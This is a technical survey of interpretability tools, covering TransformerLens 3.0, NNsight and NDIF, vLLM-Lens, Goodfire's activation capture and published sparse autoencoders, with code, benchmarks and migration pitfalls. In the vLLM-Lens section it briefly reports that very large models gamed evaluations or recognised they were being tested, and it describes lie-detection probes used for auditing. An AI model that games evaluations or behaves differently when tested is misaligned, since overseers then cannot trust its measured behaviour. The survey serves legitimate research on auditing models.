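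Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families, while version 3.0 launched with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The architectures include Llama, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, DeepSeek, the image-and-text model LLaVA, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Larson describes the support for Mamba and hybrid designs as a rough proof of concept. Small grants funded the work. Meyer asked for $10,000 to spend two months on it, plus $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring, and Nanda paid for the two months.

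The bridge launched without some of the old loader's features. It cannot yet split a model across several graphics cards, so many users cannot run the largest models it recognises. The old `HookedTransformer` still works in all 3.x versions, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

Another change is that the bridge uses the weights exactly as the developer published them unless the user asks for the processing described above.

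### One script, two sets of activations

Suppose a researcher has a script that loads GPT-2 small and reads the residual stream entering layer 5. To move it to version 3, only the loading line has to change:

```python
# Version 2
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")

# Version 3
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")

_, cache = model.run_with_cache("The quick brown fox")
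stream = cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_pre"]
```

TransformerLens versions 2 and 3 both accept the old hook name (the new one is `blocks.5.hook_in`) and return arrays of the same shape, but the values differ. If a stream vector had only four entries and the published weights made it $(5, 1, 2, 0)$, version 3 would return those numbers, while version 2 would return $(3, -1, 0, -2)$ because it subtracts the mean of 2. This reduces the vector's length from 5.5 to 3.7. LayerNorm gives the same output for both vectors, so the model's predictions match.

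The table lists what changes for GPT-2 under each version's default settings, apart from small rounding errors.

| What the script reads | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, loss, logit differences | Same | Same |
| Attention patterns, MLP neurons | Same | Same |
| Individual logits | Shifted by a constant at each token | As in the native model |
| Residual stream | Mean removed | Mean kept |
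| Value vectors and head outputs | Without the value bias | With the value bias |
| Unembedding matrix | Centred, with the final LayerNorm's weights folded in | As published |

The patching experiment above should give the same recovery scores in both versions, because it copies whole residual stream vectors and measures a logit difference. The loss in the head-ablation example may differ from 5.453 in version 3, where setting a head's values to zero also removes its value bias. In version 2, the bias stays in place because the library has already moved it to the layer as a whole. Replacing the values with their average, as Wang and colleagues did with head outputs, removes the same information in both versions and gives the same result.

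The risk is greatest when a researcher computes something from one version's activations and applies it to the other's. A linear probe or sparse autoencoder trained on centred vectors can give wrong results on uncentred ones. A script that multiplies the stream directly by the unembedding matrix to see which words score highest will also give different results, because in version 2 that matrix already includes the final LayerNorm's weights.

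The TransformerLens migration guide's remedy is to call `model.enable_compatibility_mode()` right after loading, which applies the old processing to the new model. Version 2 users who want unprocessed weights can load them with `from_pretrained_no_processing`. Researchers need to report both the version and the setting with published results, since neither is visible in the script or the hook names.

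Some of the old TransformerLens hook names need checking. In version 2, `hook_attn_out` was the attention layer's output, and `hook_resid_mid` was the residual stream after that output was added. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists both as old names for the same new hook, `attn.hook_out`. They can't both be right, though the mistake may be in the documentation rather than the code. A researcher can check this in GPT-2 by subtracting `hook_resid_pre` from `hook_resid_mid`, which should give `hook_attn_out` up to rounding.

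## Tools for models too large for one researcher's machine

The new bridge in TransformerLens can't yet split a model across several graphics cards (GPUs), and the largest open models need many. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each. A high-end GPU such as Nvidia's H100 holds 80 GB, so the weights alone need at least eleven. Few interpretability researchers have that much hardware, and those who do still have to make their hooks work on a model split across GPUs.

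NNsight and its companion service, NDIF, let a researcher run experiments remotely on models hosted by a university team. vLLM-Lens, from the UK AI Security Institute, adds hooks to vLLM, a program built to answer many requests quickly.

### Why a plain hook breaks

Engineers usually divide a model among GPUs by combining two methods, both defined in the Kempner Institute's *Distributed Inference*. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU some of the layers, and tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside each layer among several GPUs. Pipeline parallelism complicates interpretability only slightly, since a hook on layer 60 only has to run on the GPU that holds that layer. Tensor parallelism complicates it more because no GPU holds the whole layer.

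Take an MLP with neuron activations $a$ and output matrix $W$. With $G$ GPUs, each one stores some of the neurons and the matching columns of $W$, and the layer's output is a sum over GPUs:

$$Wa = \sum_{g=1}^{G} W^{(g)} a^{(g)}$$

Suppose one GPU computes $(2, 1)$ and the other $(-1, 4)$, so the MLP's true output is their sum, $(1, 5)$. A hook that runs on the first GPU before the two exchange results records $(2, 1)$. That vector has the right length and looks plausible, but it is only part of the output. The GPUs then add their parts in an operation called all-reduce, after which both hold $(1, 5)$.

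Serving engines, which run models for many users at once, cause further problems. The interpretability company Goodfire encountered most of them when it added hooks to SGLang, an open-source engine similar to vLLM, and describes the work in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. Research code normally gives the model a three-dimensional array, with one dimension each for prompts, tokens and the width of the stream. SGLang instead joins the tokens of all current requests end to end to keep the GPUs busy. Three prompts of 5, 3 and 4 tokens become one array with 12 rows, and nothing in the array marks where each prompt begins.

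A hook written for the usual layout can then go wrong without raising an error. With that layout, `stream[:, -1] = 0` zeroes the activations at the last token of every prompt. On the flattened array, the same line zeroes the last number in each of the 12 tokens' vectors, including those from other people's prompts.

SGLang also splits long prompts into chunks and runs each in a separate forward pass, so the activations for one document arrive in pieces. Engines often save time by recording the sequence of GPU operations in advance, and Goodfire found that these recordings interfere with hooks that act only under certain conditions.

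Some activations are never created during inference. By design, vLLM's optimised code computes each head's output without building the full attention matrix (vLLM, 2026). This saves memory, since one head's pattern for a 32,000-token prompt would take about 2 GB in 16-bit numbers. But a researcher who wants to know where a head attends has to recompute the pattern from the queries and keys.

### Writing an experiment in NNsight

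Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, set out to separate the code for an experiment from the code that runs the model. The researcher writes no hook functions. They open a tracing block and write ordinary PyTorch inside it. This example patches GPT-2 small on the name task, where `clean` and `altered` are the two prompts:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

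model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
layer = model.transformer.h[8]

with model.trace(clean):
    good = layer.output[:, -1].save()

with model.trace(altered):
    layer.output[:, -1] = good
    logits = model.output.logits[:, -1].save()
```

The first block runs the clean prompt and keeps the residual stream at the final token after layer 8. The second runs the altered prompt, overwrites the same vector and keeps the logits. When a block ends, NNsight keeps only the values marked with `.save()`. In a similar example with Llama 3.1 8B, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in layer 16 to 10 on the prompt "The truth is the", which makes the model reverse the sentence's meaning by completing it with a word such as "lie". The intervention takes six lines with PyTorch hooks and three with NNsight.

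NNsight runs a model's native implementation and works on any PyTorch network, including ones that are not language models. It can access values in the middle of a module, which plain PyTorch hooks cannot. Its `.source` feature rewrites a module's forward code so that a researcher can read or change each operation, such as the function that computes attention. When several prompts share one forward pass, each gets its own `invoke` block, and code in that block can access only that prompt's rows of the batch.

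With native code, names differ between models. GPT-2's layers are under `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.model.layers`, so the script above needs editing to run on Llama.

### The intervention graph and its replacement

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2025 conference, the code inside a tracing block computes nothing when Python first reads it. NNsight turns it into a plan, the intervention graph, and carries the plan out later:

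1. Inside the block, NNsight replaces the model's values with placeholders. The expression `layer.output[:, -1]` adds two entries to the graph, one for reading the layer's output and one for selecting its last token.
2. Edges called getters connect values in the model to the researcher's operations. Edges called setters connect the results back into the model.
3. When the block ends, NNsight merges this graph with the model's own graph of computations and runs the two together.
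4. NNsight hands the saved values back to the script.

The merged graph can't contain a loop. A researcher can't set layer 5 to a value computed from layer 10 of the same run, because layer 10 depends on layer 5. They have to save the value from one run and use it in another, as the example does with `good`.

An intervention graph is data that NNsight can save as a JSON file. A researcher can keep the file under version control, send it to a colleague or submit it to a remote server. NNsight covers all 217 basic PyTorch tensor operations, so the format allows most of what hooks can do.

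The drawback is that a placeholder contains no numbers, so printing one doesn't show the activation, and an ordinary `if` statement can't depend on its value. NNsight could check array shapes before the run to catch some mistakes early. Even so, vLLM-Lens's developers, who looked at NNsight before building their own tool, found the graph approach hard to debug.

Later versions changed the design. According to NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.6.2, the library copies the code out of the block and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code accesses `layer.output`, the thread pauses until the model reaches that layer. A PyTorch hook then passes the real tensor to the thread, which reads or changes it before the model continues. Researchers can therefore print activations and branch on them as in any other Python script.

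The new design has its own problems. Code must access modules in the order in which the model runs them. Accessing layer 5 and then layer 2 fails, because layer 2 has already finished. An open-ended loop over generated tokens keeps waiting for another token after the model has stopped, so the lines after it never run. For this reason, the instructions for version 0.8.4 on NDIF's current *nnsight* page give such loops a fixed number of steps.

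### pyvene and nnterp

Pyvene (Wu and colleagues, 2024) is one of two smaller libraries that can run on top of NNsight. A researcher supplies a configuration that describes where and how to intervene, and pyvene attaches the hooks that collect or overwrite the activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it as working at a higher level of abstraction than NNsight. It suits standard interventions repeated at many places in a model, but is less convenient for unusual ones that a researcher is still working out.

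nnterp deals with the naming problem. It gives layers, attention modules and MLPs the same names in every supported architecture and leaves the native implementation underneath, so one script can run on GPT-2 and on Llama. TransformerLens 3.0 now does much the same with its adapters. The main difference is that nnterp keeps NNsight's tracing blocks, while TransformerLens keeps its own hook functions and activation cache.

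### NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that keeps large open-weight models loaded and runs researchers' experiments on them. Northeastern University developed it, and it runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. On an ordinary supercomputer, each researcher reserves whole machines and loads a private copy of the model. With NDIF, many people share one loaded copy, and an experiment may occupy it for a fraction of a second.

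To use it, a researcher adds `remote=True` to the tracing block. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe what happens next:

1. NNsight downloads an outline of the model, without its weights, from Hugging Face. If the model's developer restricts access, this step fails for anyone without permission.
2. NNsight sends the experiment to NDIF, and a router passes it to the first of the GPUs that hold the model.
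3. That GPU forwards the experiment to the others. Each one receives the whole experiment but manages only its own slice of the weights.
4. The first GPU gathers the results, and the researcher's computer downloads the saved values.

Researchers can safely share a model only if one person's edits don't affect anyone else's results. NDIF applies each intervention to a single run, leaves the loaded model unchanged, and gives users who work with the parameters a copy. Anthropic's Garçon let researchers run any code on the server without this protection, so each of them needed a separate copy of the model.

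The intervention graph supported this safety argument because NDIF received a list of known operations rather than a program. Newer versions of NNsight run the researcher's own Python code. If NDIF does the same, it needs another safeguard, such as a restricted environment that allows only tensor operations.

In April 2026, NDIF's *Get Started* page listed several sizes of Llama 3.1 and some DeepSeek-R1 models among those it hosted. Its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, showed Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. All of these models were released in 2025 or earlier. Users can also have NDIF load other open models on demand, including training checkpoints, which could save researchers from storing terabytes of Pythia files.

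NDIF's pages give conflicting information about who may use it. The Get Started page says that the models are open for public use and offers a free key. NDIF's *The Fabric* says that the publicly funded computers are for educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Researchers with neither should check their eligibility before planning a project around the service. The server code is public, so they can also run it on their own hardware if they have the GPUs.

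Researchers can't use NDIF to study closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt its design and still keep their parameters secret, which would come close to the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues proposed for auditors.

### The benchmarks of NNsight and NDIF

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first timed NNsight against three other libraries on one machine with four H100s. Each library loaded a model, then ran activation patching on 32 name-task prompts. The table gives the times in seconds.

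| Library | Load GPT-2 XL | Load Gemma 7B | Load Llama 3.1 8B | Patch GPT-2 XL | Patch Gemma 7B | Patch Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that speed shouldn't decide which library to use on a single machine. They make an exception for TransformerLens, which takes about three times as long to load models, probably because it converts the weights into its own layout. Version 3.0 doesn't convert the weights by default, so that gap may have narrowed. Another exception appears in their figures, where TransformerLens took nearly three times as long to patch GPT-2 XL, although it was as fast as the others on the two larger models.

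They then compared NNsight on the same kind of machine with NNsight on NDIF, using OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On the researcher's own machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. On NDIF it was negligible because the model was already loaded. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, and NDIF was faster overall from about 3 billion parameters upwards. NDIF saves the most time for someone who runs a few quick experiments, since a researcher who keeps one model loaded all day waits for it to load only once. NDIF's speed also depends on how many other people are using the same model.

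The last comparison was between NDIF and Petals, a service in which volunteers each host a few layers of a large model. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because Petals can't run the researcher's code on its servers. Petals has to send the residual stream to the researcher's computer for editing and then receive the result.

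A rough calculation shows how much that costs. For 32 prompts of 15 tokens in a model with a stream of 4,096 numbers, one layer's stream takes up

$$32 \times 15 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 3.9 \text{ MB}$$

At the benchmark's network speed of about 60 MB per second, moving data to and from the server would take about 0.13 seconds per patched run, or more than a minute for a grid of 500. NDIF can compute the logit differences on the server and return 32 numbers per run.

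### How vLLM-Lens keeps requests apart

NDIF saves researchers from running a model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute had GPUs, but needed a way to test probes on very large models while those models generated thousands of answers. Other researchers had recently found that models of 750 billion and one trillion parameters gamed evaluations or recognised that they were being tested, and had not found this in smaller models. Researchers usually generated text with vLLM, then loaded the model again in Hugging Face Transformers to examine its activations, which was slow.

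vLLM-Lens, which Alan Cooney developed, is a plugin that does both jobs in one run. It supports the techniques that researchers use to find or change information in a model without fully understanding how the model processes it. Probes are one example. Another is steering, which adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to change what the model does. The plugin also supports activation oracles, which are models fine-tuned to answer questions in words about an activation that the researcher inserts into their own stream.

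The central problem is working out which rows of a shared batch belong to which request. It has to be solved again on every forward pass, because a new prompt contributes all its tokens while a request that is already generating contributes one. Suppose that request B asks for steering, A and C don't, and C arrives one step after the others. With rows counted from zero, the batches look like this:

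| Forward pass | Tokens from each request | Boundaries | Rows to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 5, B 3 | 0, 5, 8 | 5 to 7 |
| 2 | A 1, B 1, C 4 | 0, 1, 2, 6 | 1 |

vLLM already keeps a record of these boundaries and of the request that each stretch of rows belongs to, because it needs them to return the right text to the right user. On each pass, vLLM-Lens looks up both lists and applies each operation only to the rows of the request that asked for it. One batch can therefore contain some prompts with steering, others with activation capture and others with neither.

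With tensor parallelism, each GPU runs its own process, called a rank. After the all-reduce, every rank that shares a layer has an identical copy of the residual stream, so vLLM-Lens captures it only from rank 0. Steering has to run on all of those ranks, because if only rank 0 added the steering vector, the copies would no longer match and the next layer would combine pieces computed from different inputs.

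The plugin compresses the captured activations losslessly and holds them in ordinary memory until the request finishes. vLLM often computes a few tokens past the end of an answer, so the plugin trims any surplus activations before returning the rest with the text.

The main limitation of vLLM-Lens is that it reads and changes only the residual stream, which is complete on every rank. It doesn't give access to individual neurons or attention heads, because tensor parallelism spreads them across GPUs. A researcher who wants another hook has to edit the source code, and the plugin's page recommends NNsight or TransformerLens to anyone who needs more flexibility.

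### The benchmarks of vLLM-Lens

The developers used the 30-billion-parameter OPT model on a single GPU to generate 1,000 answers to prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and captured the residual stream at one layer for every token. For libraries that don't choose a batch size themselves, they started at 512 prompts and halved the number until the run fitted in memory. The last column uses the ratios to show how long each library would take if vLLM-Lens took ten minutes.

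| Software | Time relative to vLLM-Lens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM alone, with no activations captured | About 0.8 | About 8 minutes |
| vLLM-Lens | 1 | 10 minutes |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| NNsight's vLLM version, 0.6.3 | 10.6 | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 | 7 hours 28 minutes |

Most of the advantage comes from vLLM itself, which is roughly ten times faster than Hugging Face Transformers by the developers' estimate. The test also favors vLLM because it consists of generating text for many prompts. Someone who patches a few short prompts and only needs the next token shouldn't expect a 45-fold gain from switching from TransformerLens. In the benchmark by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, which timed that kind of work, TransformerLens was about as fast as the other tools on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

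The comparison with NNsight, including the figure of 10.6, is already out of date. NNsight's vLLM version uses the same engine as vLLM-Lens, yet it was slower than plain Transformers, which suggests a fault in how it connected to the engine. The vLLM-Lens developers agree and attribute most of the gap to problems that a planned NNsight update addresses. When they tested a provisional version of that update, it matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. NNsight has since moved on to version 0.8.4.

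The developers also caution that they ran every test on Isambard, the cluster on which they had tuned their own tool, which may have favoured it, and that they didn't test NNsight's remote execution. They think the benchmark may understate their tool's advantage in realistic audits, where a batch mixes steering, probing and plain questions, but they give no measurements for that case.

A second test covered five models, three of them too large for one machine. The developers scored 371 role-playing prompts with three lie-detection probes on machines with four H100s each. The last column is the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time.

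| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Running time (min:sec) | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM 5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 | 71 |

The whole evaluation took under four and a half minutes on a trillion-parameter model, which is fast enough for a researcher to change a probe and try again. But it required 16 GPUs, which most university groups don't have. Larger models didn't always take longer, and Kimi K2.5 finished sooner than the smaller GLM 5. The models differ in design and in the precision of their weights. At 16 bits per number, a trillion parameters would need 2 TB, more than 16 H100s can hold, so Kimi K2.5 must have run at a lower precision.

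The table includes no competing tools. The developers tried to run NNsight's vLLM version across several machines but ran out of memory, even with small models and a little over 100 prompts. At that time, NNsight's version also lacked pipeline parallelism, which vLLM-Lens used for the three largest models.

### Saving three billion activations

vLLM-Lens returns activations with each answer, which suits probes and audits. Training a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned directions, takes far more data. Goodfire wanted the residual stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens of text from Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model. Compressed, that comes to about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token. At 100 tokens per second, collecting it would take 347 days.

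Goodfire modified SGLang and avoided the hardest problems by preparing all the text in advance, so the model could process many tokens in parallel and never had to generate one at a time. Pre-recorded GPU operations offer little benefit in that setting, so Goodfire did not use them. It captured the residual stream after each MLP had added its output, because all eight GPUs then hold the complete vector. vLLM-Lens reads from a single rank for the same reason.

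The remaining difficulty was moving the data off the GPUs without holding up the model. Goodfire's software does this in stages:

1. The forward pass copies each activation to a reserved area of GPU memory and adds a short note about it to a queue.
2. A separate thread works through the queue and copies the activations to ordinary memory.
3. Another thread splits each batch into its original documents, puts the chunks of long documents back in order, and compresses the result and writes it to disk.

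A slow disk therefore doesn't stall the GPUs. Goodfire reports that one machine with eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens per second, and that ten such machines could finish in six hours. A simpler method on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. The company then trained its sparse autoencoder on the data and used the same modified engine to steer the model partway through its reasoning.

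### Matching the tool to the experiment

The choice depends mostly on which activations a researcher needs and whose GPUs will run the model.

| Experiment | Suitable tool | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a circuit head by head in a model that fits on one GPU | TransformerLens | Its bridge can't yet split a model across GPUs |
| Reading values inside a module, or studying a network that isn't a transformer | NNsight on the researcher's own machine | Module names differ between models |
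| Running one NNsight script on several model families | nnterp | Covers only transformers |
| Repeating a standard intervention at many places | pyvene | Less convenient for unusual interventions |
| Patching a model of hundreds of billions of parameters without owning GPUs | NNsight with NDIF | Unclear eligibility outside the US, and dependence on a shared service |
| Probing or steering a large model while it generates thousands of answers | vLLM-Lens | Residual stream only, and the researcher supplies the GPUs |
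| Collecting billions of activations from one layer | A modified serving engine, as at Goodfire | Substantial engineering work |

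## Published sparse autoencoders for open model families

Goodfire collected billions of activations to train one sparse autoencoder on one layer of one model. Few groups can afford to do this, but anyone who has a computer with enough memory can download the trained autoencoder and use it. Researchers therefore share sparse autoencoders much as they share model checkpoints, but each autoencoder works only with the model, layer and position within the layer that supplied its training activations.

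### Encoder, decoder and loss

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder looks instead for directions in the activations that each have one meaning. It has two parts, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

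The encoder turns an activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, into a much longer vector $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder adds up the matching columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. The columns form the dictionary, and each column, together with its number in $f(x)$, is usually called a feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

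The first term is the squared error. The second counts the active (non-zero) features, and $\lambda$ sets how much each one costs.

Suppose a dictionary has the three directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation is $(3, 4)$. If the encoder uses the same directions, the features score 3, 4 and 5. A threshold of 4.5 leaves only the third, and the decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, which matches the activation exactly with a penalty of $\lambda$. The first two features could also reconstruct the activation, but the penalty would be $2\lambda$.

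The function $\sigma$ determines which features stay active. Early dictionaries used ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and penalized the total size of the scores (an L1 penalty) instead of the number of active features. TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores for each token. JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, has a separate learned threshold for each feature.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active features per token. The two common measures of reconstruction are the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary explains and the rise in the model's next-token loss when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ during the forward pass.

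The table gives both for five of the 12 dictionaries that Bloom (2024) released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. The unmodified model's loss is about 3.3.

| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Features that ever fire | Loss with the rebuilt stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 80% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 26 | 86% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.9% | 50 | 100% | 3.44 |
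| 9 | 92.1% | 71 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |

The two reconstruction measures can rank dictionaries differently. The layer 3 dictionary explains more variance than the layer 9 one but raises the loss slightly more, so later layers must use some of what it misses. At layer 11 the loss rises by about 0.27 nats, which cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by almost a quarter.

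Neither measure shows whether people can understand the features. To test this, researchers often have a language model write an explanation of a feature from texts that activate it. A model then reads the explanation and guesses which new texts activate the feature. Lieberum and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on a reliable measure of quality.

### What it costs to train them

Training a dictionary for a small model takes little time or money. Bloom trained one on 300 million tokens in about three hours. An earlier version with twice as many features took 20 hours and cost perhaps $10. The full set of 12 dictionaries for GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 features and a stream width of 768, contains about 453 million weights, more than three times as many as the model.

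Gemma Scope provides over 2,000 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, counting versions with different L0 values separately. To make them, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Storing the activations was at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them for each new autoencoder.

A dictionary trained on one model can sometimes be reused on a closely related model. When applied to the instruction-tuned version of the 9B model, Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the base model raised the loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the instruction-tuned version did, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Lieberum and colleagues guess that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features and adds a few new ones that matter little for predicting the next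 token. If so, a base-model dictionary is likely to miss the chat-specific features, which a safety researcher may care about most.

The training text also affects how well sparse autoencoders work. Of the parts of the Pile tested, the Gemma Scope autoencoders did worst on the multilingual Europarl, probably because they were trained mostly on English text.

### The main releases

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) covers every layer of one mid-sized model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) extends Google's release to Gemma 3. The table rounds dictionary widths to the nearest thousand, and "three places" means the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

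| Release | Models | Layers | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | GPT-2 small | Residual stream at all 12 | 25K |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer and sublayer, 256 dictionaries | 32K and 128K |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | Three places in every layer | 16K and 66K, up to 1M at a few layers |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | Three places in every layer | 16K and 131K, up to 1M at a few layers |
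| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B | Residual stream at layers 10, 22 and 34 | 131K |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Three places in every layer | 16K and 256K, up to 1M at four layers |

Gemma Scope 2 provides separate versions of each dictionary for the base and instruction-tuned models. It also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, so that researchers can trace how one feature leads to another through the MLP.

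Three other releases cover Llama and Qwen models. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers only layer 50 of the 70B model and layer 19 of the 8B. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers every layer of the instruction-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, plus layers 0 to 8 of the 8B.

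Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 are the families with dictionaries at several model sizes. Gemma 3 has the most even coverage, with the same dictionary widths at all five sizes, but dictionaries of equal width aren't equivalent across models. The residual stream has 640 dimensions in the 270M model and 5,376 in the 27B, so a 16K dictionary has about 26 directions per dimension in the smallest model and 3 in the largest. A concept with its own feature in the 270M model may lack one in the 27B only because the dictionary is too small.

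Pythia, the suite built for comparing model sizes, has far fewer published sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists EleutherAI's sparse autoencoders for layers 3 and 4 of the 70M model, which keep 16 features active per token. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses another set for the same model. Gemma has more, but Google publishes neither its training data nor its intermediate checkpoints. A researcher who wants to know when a feature formed, or which text produced it, will usually have to train new sparse autoencoders on Pythia or OLMo.

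### Following one feature

SAELens is a Python library for training, loading and analysing sparse autoencoders. It can load them from its own registry, any Hugging Face repository with the right tag, or disk. Neuronpedia is a website with a page for each feature in many published autoencoders, where visitors can search features, comment on them and try steering models with them. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) took its main autoencoders, which cover six models, from Neuronpedia.

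Feature 5 of Bloom's layer 5 dictionary responds to astronomy. This script measures how strongly it fires on a sentence and then steers the model with it:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

name = "blocks.5.hook_resid_pre"
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2", device="cpu")
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gpt2-small-res-jb", sae_id=name, device="cpu")

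_, cache = model.run_with_cache("The telescope found a new galaxy")
features = sae.encode(cache[name])
print(features[0, :, 5])        # feature 5 at every token

def steer(stream, hook):
    return stream + 40 * sae.W_dec[5]

with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(name, steer)]):
    print(model.generate("Last night I saw", max_new_tokens=20))
```

The dictionary dates from early 2024, when TransformerLens removed the mean from GPT-2's residual stream by default, so the script loads the model with that setting. SAELens changed its loading code in version 6, but the example on Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page still unpacks three return values instead of one, so a script copied from there may need editing.

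**Inspection.** `features` has 24,576 numbers for each token, and the script prints the one at index 5. If the feature is about astronomy, the number should be well above zero near "telescope" and "galaxy" and zero in a sentence about cooking. The feature's Neuronpedia page shows the texts that activate it most, along with an automatic explanation. Bloom warns that the strongest examples can be very misleading. A feature whose top ten texts are all about galaxies may also respond, more weakly, to every kind of scientific writing, so a researcher should also look at weaker activations and write test sentences.

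**Steering.** The second half of the script adds the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token as the model generates text. The multiplier of 40 is a starting guess. A value that is too small may do nothing, and one that is too large makes the text incoherent. The script keeps the original stream instead of replacing it with $\hat{x}$, because at this layer the replacement alone raises the loss from about 3.3 to 3.45.

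If the model starts writing about stars, the direction is enough to cause the behaviour. The researcher should repeat the run with a random direction of the same length, since any large push changes the text. A more demanding comparison is with a plain steering vector, which is the average activation on astronomy text minus the average on ordinary text. This vector requires no dictionary, and McDougall and colleagues still list the comparison between the two kinds of steering as an open problem. To test whether the model relies on the feature, the researcher would subtract the feature's contribution from the residual stream on astronomy prompts and see whether the predictions get worse.

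### Different seeds, different features

Calling feature 5 "the astronomy feature" of GPT-2 small may be misleading, because sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights.

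Features have no natural order, so a matching algorithm paired each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. It ran once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both runs paired it with the same feature and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features met these criteria. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

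The 0.7 cut-off is arbitrary, but the similarities fell into a high group and a low group, so moving it a little should not change the result much. Not all the unshared features were noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test like the one described above. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10. But on average, features found with more seeds were easier to explain.

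Overlap between seeds was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries use ReLU, so they may depend less on the seed.

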